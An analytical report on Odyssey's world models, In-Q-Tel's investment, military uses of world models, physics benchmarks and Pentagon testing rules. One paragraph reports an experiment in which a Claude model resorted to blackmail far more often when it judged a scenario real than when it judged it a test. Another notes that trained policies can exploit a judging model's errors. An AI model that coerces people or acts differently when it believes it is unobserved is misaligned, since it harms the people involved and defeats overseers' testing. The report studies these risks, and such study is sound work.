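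Nvidia and Axiom may have planned to supply the missing $15 million and then pulled out, or other investors may have changed their amounts between May and June. Nvidia could also be one of the unnamed "others", but this seems unlikely because Odyssey had put Nvidia's name in a headline in February and had little reason to hide a second investment. The Financial Times may have worked from the earlier list. The Decoder may have counted Nvidia's existing stake as part of the new round, since it listed Jeff Dean and Elad Gil, both earlier backers, with the new investors.

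The Next Web says Nvidia's venture arm backed Odyssey's Series A four months before the June round. The timing is right, since Cameron announced investments from the venture arms of Nvidia and Samsung on February 12, 2026, but he did not call them a Series A or give an amount. EQT Ventures had led Odyssey's $18 million Series A in November 2024. That round and the $9 million Odyssey had raised earlier add up to $27 million, which is The Next Web's figure for previous funding, so the figure probably leaves out whatever Nvidia and Samsung invested.

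None of this casts doubt on In-Q-Tel's part in the deal. Both the May draft and the June press release include it.

### Amazon's cloud and chips

Along with the investment, Odyssey made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its preferred cloud provider. Odyssey will use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The two companies also plan to work together on research and on selling world models. In the May draft, Cameron wrote that Odyssey would be one of a small number of companies with access to the latest Trainium chips, but the press release doesn't include this claim.

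The Next Web called the move "diversification, not a divorce", though it suggested that the round could look like a rejection of Nvidia because Amazon and AMD both sell competing chips. "Diversification" is the better description, since AWS is a preferred supplier but not the only one, and Odyssey said it would use Amazon's Trainium chips "in addition to other chips". The Decoder omitted this qualification when it wrote that Odyssey "runs on" Trainium. Odyssey had trained its largest model on Nvidia chips only a few months earlier.

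Amazon reports that Odyssey reached 80% utilization on Trainium3, a recent version of the chip. The measure is

utilization = useful calculations per second ÷ the chip's theoretical maximum

Amazon says that using 40% to 50% of a chip's capacity normally counts as well optimized, and that Odyssey reached 80% with little help. Using more of each chip's capacity is especially useful for world models because they need so much computing for each user.

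Amazon also claims that Odyssey gets nearly twice as much useful computing per dollar as it would on typical infrastructure. This doesn't follow from utilization alone. Suppose one chip can do 100 units of work an hour and runs at 80% utilization, while another costs the same, can do 200 units and runs at 45%. The second chip does 90 useful units an hour, compared with 80 for the first. To support its claim, Amazon would also have to compare prices and peak speeds. Amazon stands to benefit from the claim because it has invested in Odyssey and sells the chip.

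For an agency with classified data, the phrase "in addition to other chips" could matter more than the 80%. If Odyssey's models worked well only on chips rented from Amazon, an agency could not easily run them on its own machines. Keyhole had to solve a similar problem in the early 2000s, when intelligence customers needed a version of its software for private networks. Neither Odyssey nor Amazon has announced a world model for private networks. Ron Diamant, the Amazon engineer in charge of Trainium, named robotics, gaming and science as uses for the partnership, but not defense.

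### What In-Q-Tel disclosed

After June 30, In-Q-Tel published a recap of the spring quarter that included one sentence about Odyssey. In-Q-Tel called the company a lab working on AI that learns how the physical world works and simulates it in real time, "with applications spanning robotics and immersive training".

Odyssey's press release, issued at least two weeks earlier, had listed robotics, science, healthcare, education, gaming and defense as uses. In-Q-Tel kept only robotics from that list and added immersive training, in which people practice inside a simulation. Both uses match the essay, in which Bekele and colleagues expected world models to affect robotics and training environments.

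In-Q-Tel's description of Odyssey did not mention defense, though Odyssey itself had. In-Q-Tel came closer to doing so with Edge, a power and communications company in the same list, whose equipment it recommended for "remote or contested environments". But each description is only a sentence long and could come from the company's own marketing, so the omission is weak evidence.

The parties have not disclosed several terms that would show what In-Q-Tel wanted:

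- how much In-Q-Tel invested, and whether it bought shares or used another arrangement, such as a loan
- whether the deal includes a work program, and if so what Odyssey agreed to build
- which government partner, if any, suggested the investment or has tested the models
- whether In-Q-Tel received its usual right to send an observer to board meetings

Air Street Press writes that Odyssey is working on simulations for robots and AI agents with "design partners it will name in time". These partners could be government agencies, but they could just as easily be robot makers or game studios.

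### The likely size of the stake

In-Q-Tel's standard terms give a rough idea of the stake. In slides for the Department of Energy, In-Q-Tel (2024) listed its usual limits as $500,000 for equity alone and $3 million with a work program. *IQT Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology* (Rubinson, 2026) gives the same limit for equity but a higher one, $5 million, for technology development agreements.

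The table applies those amounts to Odyssey as an illustration, not an estimate of what In-Q-Tel paid. It assumes that all the money bought shares as part of the $310 million and that the $1.45 billion valuation was post-money.

| Amount invested | Share of the round | Share of Odyssey |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| $500,000 | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| $3 million | 0.97% | 0.21% |
| $5 million | 1.61% | 0.34% |

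The last two rows probably overstate In-Q-Tel's ownership, because much of the money in a technology development agreement pays for engineering rather than shares. In-Q-Tel can also take part of its stake as warrants, which let it buy shares later at a fixed price.

In-Q-Tel's actual stake could still be larger than the table allows, because it announced in May that it would make fewer, bigger investments. But its budget sets a practical limit. German reports that it receives around $100 million a year from taxpayers to invest. A $20 million stake in Odyssey would use a fifth of that and be only about 6% of the round.

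A stake of any of these sizes would give In-Q-Tel almost no control over Odyssey, and In-Q-Tel describes itself as a non-controlling investor. It would have to rely on information rights, access to the staff and perhaps a contract for specific work. Cameron's preferred Nvidia chip can cost $40,000, and at that price $5 million would buy 125 chips. That sum is too small to change how Odyssey trains its main models, but it could pay a few engineers to adapt one of those models.

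### An agency's request or a watching brief

In-Q-Tel may have invested because an agency had a particular use in mind and asked it to find a supplier. Or it may have wanted to follow a fast-moving commercial field before any agency knew how to use the technology.

In-Q-Tel's recent statements about its methods make it more likely that the investment began with an agency's request. Rubinson writes that In-Q-Tel has moved from an approach centered on technology or investments to a "mission-needs-driven model". Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told German that its goal was "pilots and adoptions", meaning that agencies test a product and then put it to permanent use. In-Q-Tel also checks whether a start-up could support a technology development agreement, so its staff have probably considered what Odyssey could build for the government.

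Odyssey was also looking for such customers. It offered defense partners early access to Odyssey-2 Max in April, around the time In-Q-Tel committed. The Department of War had made simulation a priority in January. In-Q-Tel's new strategy includes autonomous machines that a world model could help train.

However, these are reasons why an agency might want a world model, and none identifies an agency that did. The new strategy is particularly weak evidence because Bowsher described it to Axios on May 5, probably after In-Q-Tel had committed to Odyssey. Rubinson's slides, which are about medical technology, describe how In-Q-Tel now wants to work, not how it chose any one company.

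In-Q-Tel announced agency backing and early military use for Keyhole, but it has disclosed nothing similar about Odyssey. Secrecy could explain the difference. However, In-Q-Tel keeps many of its investments entirely secret, and it could have stayed among the unnamed "others" in the June round if its link to Odyssey had been sensitive. Instead, it let Odyssey name it as an investor and then disclosed the investment itself.

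The openness about Odyssey makes a secret purpose somewhat less likely, but doesn't rule one out. A company can advertise In-Q-Tel's support while keeping its customers secret, as the maker of the tooth-mounted communicator does.

The case for a watching brief is that agencies want In-Q-Tel to keep them informed about new technology. A former CIA director of science and technology told Bowsher that part of In-Q-Tel's value was "no surprises". When someone brought up a new technology, the director could say that In-Q-Tel had already briefed the agency on it. World models are a natural subject for such briefings because they are improving quickly, private companies lead the field, and a foreign military could use them too.

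In-Q-Tel could have written those briefings without investing, as it does for many other companies. A stake can provide more, because an investor with information rights may see results and plans that the company does not publish. Even $500,000 would be a cheap way to learn how well large world models work and what they cost to run, which could help agencies judge both Odyssey and rival suppliers.

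*IQT's Look at the Year Ahead*, which In-Q-Tel published on March 11, two weeks after the essay on world models, suggests that world models were still a minor interest there in the spring. It described 11 trends in fields from nuclear power to drug discovery. Five concerned the use or training of AI, but none was about world models or physical AI. Rubinson's slides, with data from late April, included physical AI among about a dozen technology areas that In-Q-Tel listed for national security. The documents' different purposes may explain the difference, so it is not proof that In-Q-Tel's priorities changed in six weeks.

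The uses that In-Q-Tel has named can also be compared with what Odyssey had shown by the summer.

| Use named by In-Q-Tel | What it would require | What Odyssey had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Immersive training | Scenes that stay consistent for several people | Up to four players in a simulation based on a game |
| Robotics | Correct responses to a machine's actions | Interactive video, and error-finding tests in Minecraft |
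| Mission rehearsal | An accurate copy of a real place | Plausible places, without reliable measurements |
| Spotting patterns of activity | Video, radio and sound from real sensors | Generated video and sound, but no radio |

The closest matches are the two uses that In-Q-Tel chose for its description of Odyssey, so its staff seem to have considered this company's strengths as well as the field as a whole. But both uses are broad enough to interest almost any of In-Q-Tel's government partners, and Odyssey's demonstrations were still far from a product that soldiers or robot developers could rely on.

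An investment made to monitor the field, with training and robotics as the most likely first uses, therefore fits the public evidence better than one made at a particular agency's request. It also requires assuming fewer undisclosed facts. An agency's request would mean there was a government sponsor and probably a work program, while In-Q-Tel could have bought a small equity stake out of its own interest in the field.

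The investment could also start as a way to follow the technology and later turn into something more specific, as In-Q-Tel says its equity deals can. The October 2026 agreement described in *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* gives the Department of War's research staff "structured access" to In-Q-Tel's portfolio, so they could find a use for Odyssey's models even if no agency had one in mind in June.

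## What researchers said about military use in July 2026

Within about six weeks of Odyssey's funding announcement, two research groups published papers on world models and national security. One is a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. The other is an issue brief by Zhang and colleagues, published on July 27 by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Neither paper discusses In-Q-Tel's investment, but both explain in more detail than In-Q-Tel has why a security agency might want a world model and why it should hesitate to trust one.

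### What each paper argues

In *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer for IST, Tran (2026) argues that governments have built their AI policy around language models and are not ready for systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Tran expects such systems to help states design weapons with fewer physical tests and to let drones operate where an enemy jams their signals. An enemy could also tamper with the systems' training data. Tran mostly poses questions for policymakers instead of proposing rules, but suggests that regulators may have to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability because advance testing will miss some faults.

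Zhang and colleagues make more specific proposals. Rules for chatbots deal with what an AI system produces, and rules for AI agents deal with what it may do. For world models, the researchers would also consider whether the simulated environment is close enough to reality for its intended use. They want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of testing this and outside evaluators to run the tests. They say existing safety regimes should keep requiring field trials until those methods mature. They also want public money for shared data on robots' actions.

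One of the brief's nine authors, Fei-Fei Li, is the chief executive of World Labs, a rival of Odyssey. World Labs raised $1 billion in February 2026, and its new investors included Nvidia and AMD, according to Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026). Both chipmakers have backed Odyssey. The brief discloses Li's job and HAI's funding from Nvidia and Google, but says no outside body sets HAI's research agenda.

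World Labs would probably benefit if the government made early leadership in world models an urgent priority, as the brief recommends. It would benefit much less from independent testing. The brief also warns that systems built on explicit 3D geometry, World Labs' specialty, still fail to capture how a world changes. Its warnings about reliability therefore deserve more weight than its call for urgency.

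### Mission rehearsal

Zhang and colleagues expect world models to make training environments quicker to build and change. A planner could generate a place from photographs or a description instead of waiting for specialists to build it. The planner could then repeat an exercise in fog or with a road blocked by changing the starting conditions, without rebuilding the scene.

Units could also rehearse remotely with allies, at less cost and with less exposure to an adversary's surveillance. A country with little combat experience could test its plans in unfamiliar conditions, which might narrow the advantage of more experienced armed forces. But allies who train on incompatible commercial systems may find it harder to fight together.

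These claims are forecasts, and neither paper cites a military trial. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, one of the best-known interactive world models, could keep a scene coherent for only a few minutes at its 2025 release. The closest evidence to a trial in Tran's primer involves SIMA 2, an AI agent trained on commercial video games. It could navigate and complete tasks in Genie 3 worlds it had never encountered. This suggests that a generated world can be consistent enough to act in, but it doesn't show that practice there would improve anyone's performance in a real building.

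### Intelligence analysis

An analyst could use a world model to answer "what if" questions by starting many rollouts from the same situation, changing one action, and comparing the results. If an adversary closed a port, for example, the rollouts might show where its trucks would go instead. Specialists can already build models for such questions by hand, as DARPA planned to do for food shortages, but a world model would learn the causal links from data.

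Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may look more precise than they are, and simple statistics show why. Suppose 70% of the rollouts send the trucks north. The margin of error from chance alone, at the usual 95% level, is about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n)

where n is the number of rollouts. With 100 rollouts the margin is 9 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.9. But if the model has learned something false about which roads can carry heavy trucks, every rollout repeats the mistake. Running more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain.

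Researchers also disagree about whether a model can learn cause and effect by watching video. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out both sides. One side argues, as Cameron does, that accurate prediction requires understanding. The other replies that a model trained on video never intervenes in anything, so it can't easily tell a cause from a coincidence. This objection is especially serious for intelligence work, because "what if" questions are about interventions. Video also shows people's actions but not their intentions.

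Neither paper cites a test of a world model on an intelligence problem, so this use is a forecast too.

### Navigation without GPS

Tran's case for better drone navigation starts from a well-documented problem. Drones depend heavily on GPS, and in Ukraine both jamming, which drowns out the signal, and spoofing, which fakes it, routinely disrupt them. Older attack drones then fall back on dead reckoning:

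new position = old position + velocity × time

The errors add up, so a drone that flies at 30 meters per second and overestimates its speed by 2% will be 360 meters from its calculated position after 10 minutes. Newer drones try to correct such errors by matching the camera's view to the terrain below, but Tran considers this crude as well.

A world model could give the drone a richer picture of its surroundings from its own sensors. Tran doesn't explain the steps, but the drone would probably predict what its camera should show after each movement, compare that with the real image, and correct its estimate. It could keep track of a tower after smoke hid it. The drone would still need some kind of map, because even an exact distance to a tower can't locate the drone without a record of where the tower stands.

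The best evidence in the primer comes from V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that predicts abstract states instead of images. Engineers trained it on a large amount of video and then on 62 hours of robot data. It could then plan how a robot arm should handle unfamiliar objects in new settings. Controlling a robot arm on a bench is much easier than navigating a fast drone under electronic attack, so using world models for drone navigation was still a forecast in July.

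Tran suggests combining the two kinds of world model. A generative one like Odyssey's would generate the simulated places where a drone trains, and a model of abstract states would help the drone perceive and plan in flight.

### Logistics

Zhang and colleagues expect world models to help armed forces move supplies under attack. Planners could use them to change routes and run depots under stress, while robots on land, at sea and in the air could make deliveries despite poor communications and with only occasional human supervision.

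Planning software works out routes from lists of roads, vehicles and stocks, and In-Q-Tel backs Rune, a company that makes such software. A world model might link the plan more closely to the delivery. A robot truck with such a model could predict whether it would get across a flooded road, choose another route if not, and report the flood when its radio link returned. The next plan would then take the flood into account without anyone having to enter it.

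Some self-driving vehicles and warehouse robots already work reliably within narrow limits. But Zhang and colleagues say that most robot demonstrations still involve short tasks in controlled laboratories, and that world models that choose actions are the least mature kind. They give the example of a sea drone that rescues downed pilots and link to a June 2026 news report about a real rescue of Apache helicopter pilots, though nothing in the brief indicates that the drone used a world model. Robots that deliver supplies exist, but a supply network run with world models is a forecast.

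### Weapons design with less testing

Tran claims that world models could weaken one of the main barriers to developing advanced weapons. Governments already simulate nuclear, aerodynamic and hypersonic systems, but their software is classified, covers one field at a time and relies on decades of test results. Other states therefore need test facilities and experienced specialists to develop their own. A single model that had learned how physical systems generally behave could produce useful simulations in fields where no proven tool exists. States would then mainly need data and computing power, so less capable ones could catch up faster.

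Amy Zegart, who also co-wrote the HAI brief, takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), an interview published on August 4. She worries that adversaries and even non-state groups could try out weapons and tactics in simulation.

Tran accepts that designers would still have to check a world model against reality, yet also expects it to remove the advantage of states that already have test data. These claims are hard to reconcile. A model's predictions about hypersonic flight are credible only if it has learned from data on such flights or someone has checked it against that data, which less capable states lack. Everyday video can't replace it. Even Odyssey's co-founder, Jeff Hawke, recommends conventional software for precise work on turbulent flow.

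The claim is more plausible for cheap drones, because commercial data is plentiful and a failed test costs little. For advanced weapons, it is the most speculative of the five uses, and Tran cites no weapon designed this way.

### How well generated video follows physics

Tran's evidence about physics comes mainly from Physics-IQ, a benchmark that Motamed and colleagues introduced in 2025. They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Three cameras recorded each experiment twice, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either up to the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

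The score depends on where things move, when they move, how much they move and how closely the pixels match the real video. The simplest of the four measures is

overlap = area that moves in both videos ÷ area that moves in either

If the real ball rolls left and the generated one rolls right, the overlap is close to zero. Two real recordings of the same experiment don't match perfectly either. They overlapped by 0.678 on average, so the researchers scaled the total score to give a second real recording 100. The best of the eight model versions they tested, Google's VideoPoet, had an overlap of 0.204 and a total score of 29.5.

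Some failures looked fine frame by frame. In one real video, a burning match goes into a glass of water. When Runway's Gen 3 model continued the scene, it added a candle, which the match then lit.

The researchers also tested whether realistic videos had better physics. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, an AI model that can process video, a real and a generated version of each scene and asked which was generated. Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy near 50% means the generated videos looked very realistic. The table shows the four models for which the paper gives both figures.

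| Model | Generated videos that Gemini identified | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 55.6% | 10.0 |
| Runway Gen 3 | 74.8% | 22.8 |
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 77.3% | 29.5 |
| Lumiere, given several frames | 86.9% | 23.0 |

Across all eight versions, the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, which suggests that the more realistic models were worse at physics. With only eight data points, however, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Sora, the most realistic model, also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which isn't an error of physics. Tran calls realism and physics "essentially uncorrelated", and Motamed and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, but the study is too small to show that the two are unrelated. It does not, however, give any reason to infer good physics from realism.

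Newer methods have raised the best score on Physics-IQ. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports 62.64%, more than twice VideoPoet's result. The method produces several candidate videos and uses V-JEPA 2 to steer them toward more plausible motion. The video generator had apparently learned more physics than its first attempts showed. But producing several candidates takes extra computing, and a live simulation like Odyssey's has little time for it.

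Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-IQ Verified* that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos had unclear instructions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both problems, changed the scoring and tested six newer models.

| Model | Developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | xAI | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | Tencent | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | Alibaba | 32.2 |
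| Cosmos3-Nano | Nvidia | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | OpenAI | 26.5 |
| P-Video | Pruna AI | 25.3 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they are still far below 100. Sora 2's scores on the original benchmark also varied widely. With the original instructions, it scored 42.8 soon after its release in autumn 2025 but only 12.7 by April 2026. Better-written instructions raised the later score to 25.3. An agency that tested an online model once could be relying on a weaker version six months later.

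None of these tests included Odyssey's models. Odyssey's best published evidence in July was its score on VBench 2. Rädsch and colleagues point out that this benchmark doesn't test videos directly against real experiments.

### Faults in driving and robot models

Tran's other main source on reliability, *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* by Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), looks for errors that could cause accidents. They had five models generate street scenes from a standard collection of driving recordings, and a sixth generate scenes of a robot arm. The errors included a car appearing abruptly from behind a truck and traffic lights floating in the air.

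Two AI systems then graded the videos from 1 to 4 on image quality, consistency over time, and how well they followed instructions and the laws of physics. They also graded the driving scenes on traffic rules. The six averages ranged from 2.3 to 2.7, so Tran is right that no model averaged above 3. The models did much better at following instructions (3.0 to 3.2) than at keeping objects consistent over time (1.8 to 2.2). A robot's policy needs consistency most if it is to learn from a simulation.

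Baraldi and colleagues say human graders would have been more reliable. The models they tested are older than Odyssey-2 Max, so the scores are weak evidence about Odyssey.

They separately used a conventional simulator to test systems that control a robot arm directly. One of these, Octo, put the right object in the right place in 16% of 288 familiar tasks and in none of 75 new ones.

Faults can also be deliberate. Tran describes a February 2026 study in which researchers tampered with the inputs to driving world models. The resulting videos looked normal but contained false details, and driving systems trained on them performed worse. An enemy might therefore be able to weaken a drone or vehicle before deployment. Zhang and colleagues warn that in systems already in use, a false picture of the surroundings could lead to a misguided maneuver or strike.

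### False readiness

Even without an attacker, a flawed world model can make a machine or a plan look better prepared than it is. Zhang and colleagues call this "false readiness". It is hardest to detect when engineers use the same model to train and test a system.

Their example is a self-driving car in the rain, and some simple physics shows how the error stays hidden. Ignoring reaction time, a car's stopping distance is

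d = v² ÷ (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the grip of the tires on the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the car can see an obstacle 50 meters ahead. The simulated wet road has a grip of 0.6, while the real one has 0.4.

In the simulation, the car learns that it can travel at 87 km/h (54 mph) and still stop within 50 meters. It passes every test because the tests use the same simulated road. On the real road it would need 75 meters to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 50 km/h (31 mph). Running more of these tests would not reveal the problem, but a drive on a wet track probably would.

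The sim-to-real gap is severe when a system's test has the same flaw as its training, because the test can't reveal the loss of performance that a separate test normally would. A second simulator helps only if its errors are different. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) calls the spread of such flaws through training a "cascading risk".

A military version of this problem could be harder to catch than the wet road example, because engineers can measure tire grip but can't test against a real enemy. If the simulated enemy never uses decoys, a drone may learn to attack anything that looks like a tank and score very well in the simulation. Zhang and colleagues think false readiness is especially likely where deception or sensor interference widens the gap between simulation and reality.

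Better prediction would help, but it isn't enough to ensure safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes wrong predictions from unsafe choices. A drone might correctly predict that a route passes close to a crowd and take it anyway. In the HAI interview, Li said that leading models now get nearly perfect results on simulated tasks but that their reliability in the real world remains limited.

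Tran adds that a system might behave differently once it recognizes a test. In an Anthropic experiment with text-based AI agents, the company's Claude model resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded the scenario was a test. Tran suggests that an agent with a good world model could become better at telling tests from real situations. There is no evidence of this yet for robots or drones.

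### What the Pentagon's testing rules cover

Tran finds a gap in the Pentagon's rules for testing AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests, which check whether a system works under realistic conditions of use. Tran writes that the manual requires testers to examine the finished system, including under attack, but doesn't require them to check whether the simulated world used to train it was sound.

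In one respect, the gap is wider than Tran says. The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that engineers often use to train robots in simulation. The department promised to update the manual when testing methods for these technologies mature. A drone that learned by trial and error inside a model like Odyssey's would fall under both exclusions.

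Even the systems the manual covers could suffer from false readiness. Testers must keep a separate set of data that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. This sensibly guards against memorized answers. But the separate data may be entirely synthetic, and the passage setting these conditions doesn't require it to come from a different simulator. The same flawed model could therefore generate both the training data and the test data, with the same error in each.

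The gap is narrower in another respect. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which took effect on the same day, covers simulations whose results replace live data in operational tests. Before testers can rely on such a simulation, they must compare it with live data, estimate its uncertainty and approve it for one use. They can't approve it for conditions in which nobody has checked it. In the car example, testers would need evidence about wet roads before they could count a simulated rain test.

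A world model used to test a weapon would probably have to meet that standard, but one used only to train it would not. Other Pentagon documents may partly cover training. A broader Department of Defense instruction sets standards for validating the department's models and simulations, though it is unclear whether they apply to a contractor's own training simulator. A department guidebook dated September 2025 also recommends extensive simulation during development and data analysis to help validate models, but as good practice rather than a condition for approval.

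Zhang and colleagues write that the most useful simulator for a drone often belongs to the drone's maker, because it contains private details about the sensors and known faults. An agency that can't inspect the simulator may be unable to tell a dependable drone from one that does well only in conditions the company chose. Zegart therefore wants every government purchase of such systems to include independent tests, access to the simulation and real-world trials.

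### The comparison with China

Tran writes that China holds a "deliberate, state-backed lead" in world models. The primer gives good evidence that China has made the field a priority. A 2025 Chinese conference produced the country's first systematic research roadmap for AI in robots and other machines, which lists building world models as a priority. China's armed forces also emphasize autonomy and the use of AI across land, sea and air.

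China may have an advantage in data as well. Tran cites a March 2026 analysis by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission argues that American export controls restrict chips but not the industrial data that China gains by using AI in its factories and robots. World models need this kind of data, and more computing power can't easily replace it.

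But the priority China gives the technology and its good supply of data don't amount to a lead. The working models that Tran describes come from companies such as Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Meta and Wayve, none of them Chinese. Tran also ends with a weaker claim than the opening one, that China is "pursuing" a lead, and urges policymakers to help American and allied laboratories stay ahead.

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. They note that China's latest five-year plan treats AI for robots and other machines as a strategic industry and that the state is paying for shared data, but they are uncertain whether this can make up for a shortage of advanced computing. They write that the United States has led so far, mainly through private companies and research, while its government was only beginning to respond. An executive order on robotics was reportedly under consideration in late 2025,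 and a bill in Congress proposed a national robotics commission.

The results of Rädsch and colleagues suggest a close race between Chinese and American companies, at least in video generation. Tencent and Alibaba came second and third of six, less than three points behind xAI and ahead of Nvidia and OpenAI. The comparison is limited because it measures short videos instead of interactive simulation, and it used a small version of Nvidia's model.

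## Odyssey-3 and the control of drones, September to December 2026

On October 8, 2026, less than four months after announcing its funding round, Odyssey released Odyssey-3. Like the company's earlier models, Odyssey-3 generates video that a person can steer, but Odyssey also used it to control robot arms, humanoid robots, a car and drones, according to *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base* (Popa, 2026). Cameron called it a step toward "a single intelligence that can understand and operate in the world".

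That aim is close to In-Q-Tel's hope, in its essays on physical AI, that a general world model would let a skill learned on one machine carry over to another. If Odyssey-3 works as described, the maker of a new drone could adapt an existing model with a little data instead of training one from scratch.

### One model for several machines

Cameron bases his case for this design on his years in self-driving cars. On Nilay Patel's podcast Decoder, he said that the industry, himself included, had built the cars in completely the wrong way. In a conventional system, one model recognizes objects, another predicts where they will go and a third plans the route, with hand-written rules that suit a narrow area. In the Korean news report *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다*, 송 (2026) summarizes the argument that such a car may have learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of driving and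 still stop dead when something unfamiliar happens.

Failures are much easier to trace in the conventional design than in a single large model, and that matters to a military buyer. After a crash, engineers can check whether the first model detected the pedestrian and whether the third model's plan included braking.

Odyssey-3's training begins with general video instead of recordings of particular tasks. The data combines internet video, licensed first-person footage from cameras worn by workers, and physics simulations. Cameron acknowledged that scraped internet video is now the subject of lawsuits and that recording workers this way sounds dystopian. The simulations may help with physics, but learning from examples is weaker than having physical laws built in, because a model trained on a million simulated falling objects can still generate one that floats.

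The model has 14 billion parameters, which Cameron considers large for a world model, though the biggest language models have trillions. It comes in two versions. According to the Chinese news report *Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场* (杨, 2026), the standard version balances physical accuracy against the cost of generating video, while Odyssey-3 Pro puts accuracy first. In the preview, a user can explore a scene in first or third person, move the camera separately and trigger events.

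To control a machine, the model also has to learn how that machine moves and where its cameras are. A drone can climb or slide sideways, which a car can't, and a camera on a robot's wrist has a very different view from one behind a windshield. Odyssey therefore shows the model a few examples from each machine, including its camera angles and possible movements. Cameron wants to reduce this to one example and eventually none, so that the model would work out an unfamiliar machine on its own.

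There are two main ways to get from a world model to a policy. Engineers can train the base model further on demonstrations, so that it produces actions as well as images. Or they can let a separate policy practice inside the simulation, where it tries to maximize

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step and E is the expected value. A simulated drone might earn points for getting closer to a doorway and lose them for touching a wall. After many rollouts, training makes the drone more likely to take the actions that earned more points.

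Collisions are harder to detect with the second method than in a conventional simulator. A game engine calculates when a drone hits a wall, but a world model that produces only images needs something else, usually another AI system, to judge whether a collision happened. The policy may learn to exploit that system's mistakes.

According to Popa's account of the launch, Odyssey's robot arms learned from demonstrations, and the model also generated environments in which AI agents could train. Popa does not say how much of the car's and drones' practice took place in simulation.

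### What the robots, car and drones did

The table lists the demonstrations that Popa describes.

| Machine or setting | What Odyssey reported | Data used to adapt the model |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | Completed tasks and recovered from errors such as a missed grasp | Tens of hours of demonstrations |
| Humanoid robots | Policies built by the robot company Flexion coped with changes in lighting | Not given |
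| Car | Drove on real roads in India | About 20 hours |
| Drones | Flew indoors | Not given |
| AI agents | Trained in generated environments | Not given |
| Video game | Played *Grand Theft Auto V* | Not given |

The robot arms provide the most interesting evidence because they recovered from errors that were not in their demonstrations. A robot that only copies its examples tends to fail after a missed grasp, since the examples do not show what comes next. The base model may have supplied the missing knowledge.

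Cameron described a similar case in December. Odyssey told two robot arms to turn on a lamp that was unplugged, and the model had them plug it in first. One gripper couldn't turn the plug the right way, so it passed the plug to the other arm, which turned it, and the arms finished the job. Cameron said that nobody had told the model to do this. However, the company chose which example to share, and Cameron didn't report how often the arms failed.

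The 20 hours refers to the amount of data used to train the driving policy, not the length of a safety test, and Popa does not specify whether the data came from real roads or simulation. At an average of 30 km/h, 20 hours of driving would cover 600 km. A hazard that occurs once every 10,000 km would have only about a 6% chance of appearing in that data, so the car's response to it would have to come from what the base model learned from other video. Odyssey claims that this works, but a drive without a crash is weak evidence for the claim because the car may never have met such a hazard.

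The drones matter most to In-Q-Tel's government partners, but there is the least public evidence about them. Flying indoors is an achievement for a general model because walls usually block GPS, so the drone has to find its way by other means, as it would when searching a building. But an indoor test normally covers short distances, with a good radio link and no wind or rain. Popa mentions no test outdoors or against enemy jamming.

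None of the three reports gives the number of trials or a success rate for any machine. The only failures Popa mentions are those of the rival systems that Flexion's policies beat when the lighting changed. Trial counts would make a big difference. If a drone completes n flights without a crash, the highest crash rate that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% level, is about

3 ÷ n

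Ten flights without a crash could therefore come from a drone that crashes on as many as 26% of its flights. To be reasonably sure that the drone crashes less than once in 100 flights, Odyssey would need about 300 flights in a row without a crash, under the conditions of the drone's intended use.

### Scores on Physics-IQ Verified and WorldMark

Popa reports that Odyssey-3 Pro scored 66.1 on the video-to-video part of Physics-IQ Verified and that Odyssey calls this the best result so far. The benchmark, a corrected version of Physics-IQ, compares model-generated videos with recordings of real experiments. The leaderboard also includes models from Nvidia and Black Forest Labs, a company best known for generating images.

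This score can't be compared directly with those of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested, because those models started from a single image, which cannot show which way a ball is rolling, while a model in the video-to-video test starts from video of the ball already moving. On the image test, the best score among 17 models in mid-September was 45.5, from *StrucPhysVideo* (2026). That paper also found that descriptions that emphasized physics raised the scores of two other models, so results depend partly on the instructions.

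Odyssey's score is also the best of eight attempts at each task, which can raise it a lot. If a model's scores on a task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of eight attempts will on average be about 14 points higher than the model's average, so a model that averaged 52 on single attempts could score 66. The gap for Odyssey-3 Pro may be smaller or larger, and Popa doesn't say whether the other companies' models also had eight attempts.

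The meaning of the score also depends on who or what picked the best attempt. If Odyssey picked it by comparing each video with the real one, the score shows what the model can sometimes predict, but a drone could not use the same method because the events would not have happened yet. Another AI system could choose the most plausible attempt in advance, but this would require generating eight videos instead of one, which would be difficult in a live simulation.

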